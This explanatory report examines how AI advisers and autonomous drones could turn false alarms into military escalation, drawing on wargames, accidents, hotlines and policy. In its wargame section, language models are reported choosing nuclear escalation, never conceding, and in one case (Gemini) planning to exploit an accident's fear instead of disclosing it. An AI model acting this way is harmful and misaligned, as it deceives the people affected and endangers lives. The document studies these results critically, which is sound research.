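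In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the program's random "accidents" escalated it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost every game without one and usually went no further than deploying nuclear weapons. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won three-quarters of the time and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne acknowledges that the two sets of games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

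The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time for each decision. The experiment therefore shows how a model behaves when it is about to lose, but not how well it judges a warning under time pressure.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) found that a closing window of opportunity had much less effect. Chupilkin gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 640 short descriptions of possible military interventions, ran each 100 times, and asked it to score invading from 0 to 100. The average score was about 35. High public support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, but a closing window mattered in only two of the five scenarios. In Payne's games, missing the deadline could mean losing everything, whereas Chupilkin's window was one item in a list of seven, which could explain much of the difference in results. The window had more effect on the scores of two more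 advanced models.

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 expert-written questions about nuclear policy. In the 76 questions about escalation, the models had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers across all the topics.

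The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The combined rate of threats and use averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike raised this rate significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

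When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once and got a calm answer could have been advised to make a nuclear threat if they had asked again.

#### Why the 2026 results look so different

Nuclear use occurred in 95% of Payne's games but in less than 2% of Jensen and colleagues' answers. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, it would occur in about 47% of such games, which is still far below 95%.

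The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies, because GPT-5.2 took part in both. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study but almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. Payne's rules are a more likely reason. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. The benchmark had no winner and asked for a single recommendation. Together, the studies suggest that the situation and the reward can matter more than a model's general reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

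### Which studies included a false alarm

These results are often cited as warnings about AI in a crisis, but an adviser that escalates in a real conflict poses a different problem from one that accepts a false report. The table shows what the players knew about an attack.

| Study | What the players learned | Could the report be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | An invasion or a cyberattack in two of three versions | No, both were real events in the game |
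| Elbaum and Panter | No attack at the start | There was no report |
| Chupilkin | In one scenario, that a country "may be rebuilding" banned weapons | Yes, but the strength of the evidence never changed |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | The moves in nine earlier rounds | No, the history was fixed |
| Payne | In one scenario, "credible evidence" of a coming nuclear strike | Yes, but the instructions treated it as true |
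| Jensen and colleagues | In the published escalation example, strikes that had already halved the country's nuclear forces | No, the example states them as fact |

Lamparth's players also had to respond to a crisis, not decide whether a report of one was true.

Payne's "first strike" scenario comes closest to a false alarm. According to the instructions, the opponent might launch within hours, the side striking first would probably survive, and failing to act meant "certain destruction". Both sides apparently received these instructions, so each model got a warning about an opponent that had not yet chosen to attack. But the instructions also supplied the conclusion to draw from the warning.

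When Gemini and GPT-5.2 played this scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. In a game against Gemini, Claude suggested that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning" and chose to de-escalate. A language model can therefore raise the possibility of misperception even when its instructions discourage doubt, though one example is too few to tell how often it would.

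None of the options let the models simply verify the warning. The closest was a border operation with reconnaissance flights, which was itself an escalation. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they also left out a request for more information. When they added "none of the above" in a small follow-up, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Because the original test left out the safest response to a doubtful report, it cannot show whether the models would recommend that response.

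The accidents in Payne's games tested accidental escalation, a related but separate problem from false reports. One side's nuclear action sometimes became more extreme by chance, and the opponent saw the action without knowing it was unintended. At least one such accident happened in 86% of the games. In one game, Gemini planned to exploit the fear its accident had caused instead of explaining the mistake.

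### Human players with new tools

In practice, a language model would usually advise a person, so the result would depend on whether that person followed the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public as they used AI decision support. The cadets judged AI more accurately and were less prone to automation bias. This suggests that training can help, although the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways. The study also warns that procedures could do harm by telling staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, as the Patriot crews' training did in 2003.

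In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargames at the Hoover Institution, is more worried about young soldiers. She thinks they may overestimate their own judgement and be reluctant to challenge an AI system. Her concern and the West Point result can both be right, because cadets may use AI better than civilians but less well than experienced officers, whom the study did not test.

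Schneider draws on wargames she ran with human players. In one, the players were on the brink of nuclear war with no good way out, and some received a new cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that the scope and duration of its effects were uncertain, but many ignored this and relied on the weapon. Overestimating it made them more likely to strike the enemy's nuclear forces first, and players who knew little about nuclear strategy were especially inclined to do so.

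These players had a cyber weapon, not an AI adviser, and Schneider's article gives no figures for the result. But a false alarm could put commanders under similar pressure. A frightened commander may trust an AI system because it seems to offer a way out, especially if it supports what the commander already wants to do. None of the studies described here gave human players both an AI adviser and a false report of attack, so they don't directly measure how the two would interact.

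### How far games can predict a war

Neither language models nor human players face the consequences of real combat in a war game. Real leaders may be more cautious because they fear those consequences, or more reckless because they are tired and frightened, and a game cannot show which effect would be larger. Games can still show which choices are more common under the same rules, which is useful when engineers compare two versions of an AI adviser.

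The referee can also change the result. In the games run by Rivera and by Elbaum and Panter, the referee was a language model that described the state of the world after each day, and the players responded to that description. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how much such a referee's judgements vary by giving AI referees 378 actions from nine scripted games, with the dice rolls kept fixed. Running a referee again changed 14% to 16% of the outcomes when it could set the difficulty freely, and 3% to 6% when it could only adjust a number from a rulebook.

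The study has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein works for a project that runs such exercises. It also measured the referees' consistency, not their accuracy. But a difference between two AI players that meet only a few times could come partly from the referee. Payne avoided much of this problem by calculating gains with fixed rules, though those rules rewarded escalation.

Another limit of these studies is that a military system may have secret documents, special instructions and other software that change the model's answers. Companies also replace their models quickly, and GPT-5.2's successor may not behave as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each system in the form that staff will use.

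A more relevant game would give officers a mixture of true and false warnings and let them wait, check, protect their forces, warn the other side or strike. Half of the teams would have an AI adviser. The researchers should record how long each team spent checking, how many false alarms led to a strike and how many real attacks the team failed to stop.

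## Using autonomous systems near an adversary

A commander who decides to wait for more information may still have armed drones on patrol, and some of them may be able to turn, pursue or fire without further orders. Their actions depend on rules that someone wrote weeks or months earlier without knowing exactly what situation the drones would face.

### What the commander delegates

A commander can delegate some decisions and keep others. A patrol boat might steer itself, for example, while a person ashore controls its gun.

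| What the commander delegates | What the system decides | How an accident could start a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Course and speed | The boat strays across a border or hits another vessel |
| Tracking | What to follow, how closely and with which sensors | The other crew takes a close pursuit or a targeting radar for the start of an attack |
| Self-defence | Whether something is threatening enough to fire at | The boat fires at a harmless vessel |
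| Attack | Which object to hit, and when | The boat hits a civilian or neutral vessel, or starts a fight no leader ordered |

The boat is an autonomous weapon system only in the last two rows. The first two can still cause trouble, because the other side cannot tell whether a boat crossed a border because of a navigation error or because someone sent it. Even when the boat may fire only in self-defence, the software decides what counts as a threat. When the boat has permission to attack, the commander chooses an area and a type of target but may not know in advance what the boat will hit.

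Uncrewed vessels already operate in tense waters. According to anonymous officials cited in *Drone boat picked up downed US Army helicopter pilots*, an American drone boat rescued the two crew members of a helicopter that went down off Oman in June 2026.

### Firing before anyone can intervene

A supervisor can stop a mistaken shot only by noticing the mistake, checking it and sending an order before the weapon fires. Suppose a drone fires eight seconds after it classifies an object as an attacker. The operator needs three seconds to see the alert, ten to study the camera image and two to send a command. The operator has the authority to veto the shot, but the command would arrive seven seconds too late. More time would not guarantee a better result, since the Patriot crews of 2003 had up to a minute and still accepted a wrong classification.

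Self-driving cars offer some evidence of what happens when machines react to things that are not there. Cummings (2026) reports that half of their crashes happen when another vehicle hits them from behind, compared with about 30% for human drivers. In many of these crashes, the car seems to have braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist, and the driver behind could not stop in time. The cause of this false braking is unknown, but shadows and a low sun may contribute, as sunlight on clouds probably did in the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

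Those percentages do not prove that self-driving cars are hit from behind more often. If human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of them from behind, and self-driving cars avoided 40 of the other 70, the share of rear-end crashes would rise from 30% to 50% even though their number stayed the same. But the crashes suggest that a machine can react to a false detection too quickly for the people nearby to adjust.

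When a self-driving car detects an obstacle, it brakes, which is usually safe. But an autonomous patrol boat that stopped suddenly in front of a foreign warship could cause a collision, and if the boat had permission to defend itself, it might fire.

### Two patrol drones in a loop

Two machines can also provoke each other when neither has misidentified anything. In a hypothetical example, North and South each patrol their own side of a sea boundary with an armed drone boat. The boats are 400 metres apart, sailing in the same direction at 10 knots.

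If a nearby foreign boat is moving faster than North's boat, North's boat must speed up until it is 2 knots faster, so that it can block a turn towards the coast. It must also fire at any boat that exceeds 30 knots within 500 metres, because only an attacker would normally move so fast at that distance. South's boat has the same speed rule, but it may fire only if someone fires at it first. Each boat checks the other's speed and responds five seconds later.

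| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | South's boat speeds up to 12 knots to clear a fishing net |
| 5 seconds | North's boat goes to 14 knots |
| 10 seconds | South's boat goes to 16 knots |
| 15 to 45 seconds | The boats take turns to speed up, until North's is at 30 knots and South's at 28 |
| 50 seconds | South's boat reaches 32 knots, and North's boat fires |
| 51 seconds | South's boat fires back |

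Clearing the net and each speed increase up to 30 knots were harmless. The speed increase at 50 seconds differed from the earlier ones only in crossing a limit in North's software that South didn't know about. South's rule of never firing first was more cautious than North's, but it still turned one shot into an exchange of fire.

Each navy could have tested its boat thoroughly and found nothing wrong. Against an ordinary vessel doing a steady 12 knots, either drone would have gone to 14 knots and stayed there. The loop appears only when the two drones meet, and rival navies don't test their weapons together. Afterwards, each boat's log would show the other repeatedly speeding up. A human crew could get into the same race, but someone would probably wonder what the other boat was doing and radio it.

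This is accidental escalation, because nobody on either side decided to fire. *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI*, an ITPro article on a white paper by Peter Eckersley, reports his warning that failures in software for choosing targets, controlling fire or responding to incoming aircraft could spread from one system to another and cause such engagements.

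### The comparison with the 2010 flash crash

In May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another's sales. Some people fear that autonomous weapons could react to one another in a similar way and cause "flash wars". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses this term and the wider worry that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to unwanted escalation.

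The comparison explains well how sensible programs can produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but it is weaker as a forecast. A trading program can sell thousands of times a minute, while a boat takes time to turn and carries limited ammunition. Most weapons are also not allowed to fire at a foreign vessel in peacetime without an order. There appears to be no public record of two states' autonomous weapons starting a fight through such a loop.

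But markets have protections that rival armed forces lack. After the crash, American stock markets introduced "circuit breakers" that pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests a military version that would automatically restrict what AI systems may do once the intensity of a conflict passes a set threshold, giving leaders time to assess the situation.

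A stock exchange can stop all trading at once, but nobody can make two rival navies pause together. If only one side pauses, it may be exposed to a real attack, and an enemy that knew the threshold for pausing could deliberately trigger a pause before attacking. Sinking a ship by mistake also can't be undone, unlike some mistaken trades, which an exchange can cancel.

One side can still break some loops by itself. If South capped its boat's speed at 20 knots, North's boat would settle at 22 and neither would fire. South would not need North's agreement, or even to know its boat's rules. South would give up the ability to keep pace with a faster boat, which may matter little on a routine patrol but a great deal in a war.

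RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. In the game, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Some players changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve, which is risky because a setting that makes a threat more convincing may also make an accident more likely. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting human signals, especially signs that the other side wants to de-escalate.

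The study was exploratory, and RAND recommended more games with other scenarios. A single game can show that this kind of escalation is plausible, but not how often it would happen or whether crewed forces in the same crisis would have done better.

### Was it an order, a malfunction or a hack?

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of a harbour in California when the drone's engine came on. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, and rescuers pulled the captain from the water. A Navy command told DefenseScoop that the drone had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault was responsible (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

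Later accounts differ. The Maritime Executive reported that a person had sent the command. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's own systems and the separate software that made it autonomous. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an article calling for binding limits on such weapons, refers to a "rogue drone" that had escaped human control for three minutes. Reuters' source is probably the best informed but is anonymous, and the Navy and the boat's manufacturer declined to comment.

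A second accident followed within weeks. During another test off California, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, another company's drone boat hit it at high speed. In the video, the moving boat rides over the other's bow and appears to keep going. A viewer who didn't know both boats belonged to the same navy could easily mistake this for a deliberate ramming.

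Both accidents happened in home waters, during tests, with witnesses nearby. A foreign navy whose boat had capsized would have known less and had more reason to suspect an attack. It would also have had to consider whether someone had hacked the drone. Nobody has suggested that hackers caused the California accidents, but a drone that accepts a forged command starts its engine just as it would for a genuine one. Even the drone's owner might need days to work out whether the command was forged, and the hacker might be a third country that wanted the two sides to fight.

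Claiming that an attack was a malfunction does little to settle the matter, because a government that had ordered the attack might say the same. Actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing. After the June accident, the Navy suspended the exercise to review safety, and a rival can see when a state has withdrawn all its drones from an area. Sharing the drone's log would be even better evidence, though it might reveal how the weapon works. Leaders may also choose to say nothing. In Payne's simulated crises, the instructions prompted the language models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none ever did.

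#### Experiments on blame

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies of how people assign blame when humans and autonomous machines act together. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a person or a machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

If governments think as the participants did, attributing a forbidden act to a drone will not make the act seem less serious, although it might move some of the blame away from the drone's operators. That assumption is very uncertain, because the participants were judging individual agents, not trying to work out whether a hostile state had ordered something.

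Other recent experiments cover related questions. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied how autonomous a system was and measured how much Americans blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) tested whether automation made members of the British public expect an accident, using scenarios of a Russian nuclear threat in which either a human or an automatic system controlled the launch. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 experiment in several countries, examines whether factors such as the risk of misidentifying targets change public approval. None of these experiments tests how officials interpret an unexplained act by a rival's drone, which is what a government would need to know.

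### When the side that loses a drone holds back

There is better evidence about what happens after someone shoots down a drone. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to the same incident, in which the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and, for the other three, a similar plane whose crew of four all died.

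None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, and all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend a strike anyway, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that all three were teams that lost a crew.

The discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone made jokes about it, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to deter another attack, so they proposed diplomatic protests, a higher alert or a show of force. One team planned to send fighter jets with future drones, which would put pilots back in danger. Teams that had lost a crew talked about bringing the bodies home and looking weak. Two of the three planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the remains.

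Seven games is a small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike, and on average chose milder ones when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed. This was true even when the crewed aircraft's pilot survived, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

Some real events fit the pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. These cases differ in more than whether a crew was on board, which is why the randomised games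 are useful.

The players were all American, and no opposing team could react to their plans. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones, especially if it has only a few. The games tested responses to losing a remotely piloted drone, not to a rival's autonomous drone killing a country's sailors by mistake. In that case the country would have deaths to avenge, so the result for the crewed aircraft might be the better guide.

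A milder response to each incident may also lead to more incidents. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they do not expect retaliation. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the manoeuvres would have broken a US–Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the American aircraft had carried a crew. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, says that armed drones may also make governments more willing to start using force, because the risk to their own side seems low.

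In *Game of Drones*, an earlier version of the argument, Lin-Greenberg accepted that drones would make clashes more frequent but expected them to be less intense. Drones would reduce the total number of retaliatory strikes only if the lower chance of retaliation outweighed the increase in clashes. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft leads to a retaliatory strike half the time, and the loss of a drone one time in 20. If using drones leads to ten times as many shootdowns, there will be as many strikes as before. The Forge, an Australian military education site, contrasts Lin-Greenberg's findings with a report in which the American research organisation CNA expects automated systems to increase escalation, but describes CNA's case as largely conceptual. The experimental evidence is therefore stronger for restraint than for escalation after the loss of a drone, but the effect on the number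 of clashes remains uncertain.

### Limiting what a drone can start

A commander can reduce these risks before the drone leaves port. The simplest way is to limit where it may go, but the limit has to include a margin for error. If the drone's position could be wrong by 500 metres and it needs 300 metres to turn round, a limit less than 800 metres from the border will not reliably keep it out of foreign waters. The margin should be wider if jamming or spoofing is likely. Permission to fire should also expire after a set time, because the commander gave it based on what was known about the area that day. After it expires, the drone can still navigate home.

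Holding fire unless a person gives permission prevents the worst result of a false identification. The usual objection is that a drone may be destroyed while it waits. That risk is a strong reason for a crewed ship not to wait, because its captain has lives to protect, but a much weaker one for a drone on a peacetime patrol. Lin-Greenberg's players thought a lost Predator was not worth a fight. Most of them also thought Katunia might learn something from the wreckage, but still judged that this did not justify the risk of recovering or destroying it. The objection is stronger if the drone is protecting people, or if an enemy could destroy enough drones to open the way for an invasion.

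The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems that scan for civilians and for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack when they detect either. This safeguard adds little protection if it relies on the same camera and model that misidentified the target.

Operators also need a way to recall a drone. Under principles the US Defense Department adopted in 2020, its AI systems should have a way to be deactivated. But switching a boat off is not always safe, as the stalled drone in the California collision showed. A better recall order makes the weapon safe and sends the boat home by a planned route. The boat should do the same if it loses contact, because an enemy can jam the radio. The command link also needs strong authentication so that only its operators can give the boat orders.

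Recalling a system may still be too slow to stop a loop. In the patrol boat example, an operator who noticed something odd at 40 seconds and needed 15 more to intervene would be five seconds late. North could instead program its boat to change speed no more than three times in response to the same vessel, then hold its speed and alert a person. With that limit, North's boat would have held at 22 knots and South's at 24, and the operators would have had time to talk.

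Finally, a drone should behave in ways the other side can recognise. It can keep a steady course near foreign ships, carry lights, leave its targeting radar off and announce by radio what it is doing. The navy can also publish a few simple rules for its drones, such as never exceeding 20 knots within a kilometre of another vessel. Predictable drones are easier to avoid or trick, so a navy might use such rules only on peacetime patrols. Drones also need to respond to simple signals. If a foreign boat slows down and turns away, the drone should back off too, even though an attacker could fake the signal to get closer. A navy can accept that risk when it stands to lose only the drone, but probably not when the drone is guarding a ship with people on board.

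## Stopping and correcting a false alarm

An armed force can correct a false alarm by withdrawing the mistaken report before its own people act on it. If someone has already acted, for instance by launching a missile by accident, the government has to explain the mistake to an adversary who may have good reason to doubt the explanation.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. At the state's emergency agency, a supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message to the incoming shift. The recording included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert later told investigators he had believed the attack was real. The software prompted him to confirm the alert but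 did not require a second person's approval.

The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, reconstructed what happened next:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 08:09 | The agency tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 08:10 | The US military command in the Pacific confirms that there has been no launch |
| 08:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but sends nothing to people who already have it |
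| 08:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 08:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones |

The agency had confirmed by 08:10 that the alarm was false, but it took another 35 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, 38 minutes after the alert. Staff had no prepared text for a false alarm and consulted federal officials about using the alert system for a correction. A missile from North Korea would have taken roughly 20 minutes to arrive, so the correction came after it would have hit. The agency later required two people to approve an alert and wrote a correction message in advance.

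An officer who withdraws an intelligence report faces a similar problem, because deleting it from a database doesn't alert people who have already read it. If five offices received the report and each forwarded it to four others, 25 offices have it, and a correction sent only to the original five would miss 20.

Whoever discovers a false alarm should first call the person closest to acting on it. For the false report about the Chinese ship, that would have been the commander of the boarding party. The correction should identify the report by number, tell people not to act on it, and give the reason. Captain Herrick's message from the Gulf of Tonkin expressed doubt about his earlier reports but did not withdraw them, so officials had to weigh the message against the reports.

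Recipients also need a reason to trust the correction, since an enemy could forge one to make defenders stand down during a real attack. The sender should use an authenticated channel, and the recipient should call back on a known line to confirm it. Software can record which later documents used the withdrawn report. But if a language model has rewritten the claim without its report number, documents that repeat it are harder to find.

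### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it could be a missile from an American submarine. Petrov's 1983 argument that nobody starts a war with a handful of missiles was less reassuring in this case, because a single missile might have been meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

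The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian officers had concluded that the rocket was no threat to Russia by the time it came down near Spitsbergen, about 24 minutes after launch. Accounts differ on how dangerous the incident was. Sceptics point out that relations with Washington were fairly good, and that Yeltsin had reasons to show he was in command during a failing war in Chechnya.

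Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. A launch notification can prevent a false alarm only if the radar crew has it and can compare it with the time, place and direction of the launch they detect.

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through centres staffed day and night. Under the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a much larger group of countries are meant to announce ballistic missile and space launches, but the code is voluntary. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where their officers would share warning data, but it never opened.

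A simple remedy for the 1995 failure is for the sender to ask the warning centre itself to acknowledge the launch notice, and to delay the launch until it does. Software could display the notice beside the matching radar track, but it should not remove the track, because an attacker could send a false notice. A notice of one research rocket also would not account for a second missile.

### The missile India fired by accident

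On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military said it detected the missile at 18:43 and that the missile came down at 18:50. Pakistan described the intrusion publicly the next day, and India admitted the accident on 11 March.

India and Pakistan had a hotline between senior army officers, an agreement to announce ballistic missile tests, and another on accidents involving nuclear weapons. The agreements did not clearly apply, because the missile was an unarmed cruise missile launched by accident. India could still have used the hotline, but Pakistan complained that it had received no immediate warning.

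A call from India could hardly have got through before the missile landed, but it could still have influenced Pakistan's decision on how to respond, which remained open for much longer than seven minutes. Bloomberg later reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. If the report is correct, Pakistani officers had to infer this when India could have told them.

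India's first statement blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August, after an inquiry, it dismissed three air force officers for not following standard procedures. A government that names a cause before investigating may later have to change its account and look dishonest, even if its first version was an honest guess. In the first hour, India needed only to say that the launch was unintended, that the missile was unarmed, and that its crews had made the other launchers safe. The dismissals later made India's explanation more credible because they involved a sacrifice, but India did not accept Pakistan's demand for a joint investigation.

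### How a hotline works

A hotline is a permanent, regularly tested connection between two governments or military commands. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The line carried typed text instead of speech, which gave both sides an exact record and time to translate.

In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. Israel said the attack was a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving an American carrier were going only to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow could compare his message with what the aircraft did.

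A hotline can help correct a false alarm only if the other side answers. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defense secretary. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline but have made limited use of it. Governments are most likely to close such lines when relations are bad, which is also when a false alarm is most dangerous.

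### Incidents at Sea, and a version for drones

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships often harassed each other, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 requires the two navies' ships to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions and to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together. They may not simulate attacks, for instance by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. After a collision, the navies exchange information through their attachés, and officers meet every year to review incidents. The agreement does not limit the size of either fleet or set a fixed distance between ships.

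Such rules prevent a crew from mistaking a close pass for the start of an attack. They cannot stop deliberate collisions, as in 1988, when Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there. They also would not have prevented the false alarm of 4 August 1964, when American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by boats that were not there.

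The United States and China have a weaker counterpart, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that meetings under the agreement stopped in August 2022 and resumed in April 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met most recently in Shanghai in November 2026 and reviewed how the two sides had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

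*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" that builds on both arrangements. It would create a forum for states to share information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, so that an accident is less likely to escalate.

The forum could be useful, but a foreign crew cannot tell whether a drone boat uses machine learning, so an agreement that covered all uncrewed vessels would be easier to apply. It would need rules that engineers can write into software, such as the speed cap in the earlier patrol boat example, because a drone may not recognize an improvised signal that a captain would understand.

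#### What a state could say about a malfunction

| What the owner could say | How the other side could check it | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| When and where the drone left its planned route | Compare this with its own radar records | The drone's mission and the range of its sensors |
| That the owner has recalled all similar drones | Watch whether they leave the area | The fault that prompted the recall |
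| What the drone will do next, such as stop and switch on its lights | Watch the drone | How the command link works |
| What the log shows for the minutes of the encounter | Compare speeds and times with its own recordings | The software and the rest of the log |

The owner could also immediately send a digital fingerprint of each minute of the log, before deciding what to release. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and it would be different if the data were changed. When the owner releases a few minutes of the log, the other side can check that nobody has altered them since the fingerprints arrived. It cannot check whether the log was falsified before then, so its own radar recordings still matter.

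The owner does not have to name a cause. It may not know the cause yet, or it may not want to admit that it was hacked. It can promise to report again by a stated time, and keeping that promise would add some credibility, whatever the report contained.

### Rules on military AI in December 2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, and engineers must test them in realistic conditions.

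The directive does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that officials neglected these systems because they assumed that software that only advises people leaves human judgement intact. They counter that the software narrows the choices before a person sees them. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves such a system, keep readable logs of the system's reasoning and require a legal review. Operators would also have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage.

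The proposal is right that the directive has a gap. In the Minab and Chinese ship cases, the concern was about AI that informed people, not a weapon that chose its own target. A directive covering every program that informs a commander would be unworkable, so the proposed accountability rule covers only systems that generate targets or recommend lethal force. But a chatbot that misidentifies a ship's cargo may do neither, so the amended directive might not cover it either. Reviewing every target at every stage would also take time, and hurried reviewers miss more errors. In its defence act for 2026, Congress separately ordered a standard framework for assessing AI models, which could cover chatbots.

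Sixty countries, not including China or Russia, support the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Its supporters pledge to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, but the declaration is not legally binding.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2022 American policy had gone further by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. This matters for false alarms because "informing" could include the warning that reaches the president.

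Xi and President Trump apparently extended the principle in November 2026. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) The agreement probably would not cover a single shot from a patrol drone, and a person who believed a false report would still count as involved.

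Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The group holding these talks works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. It was asked to prepare elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force that December. Such a treaty could ban weapons that attack without adequate human control, but it would probably not cover a mistaken report that led a person to fire an ordinary missile.

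### What became of the US–Chinese AI channel

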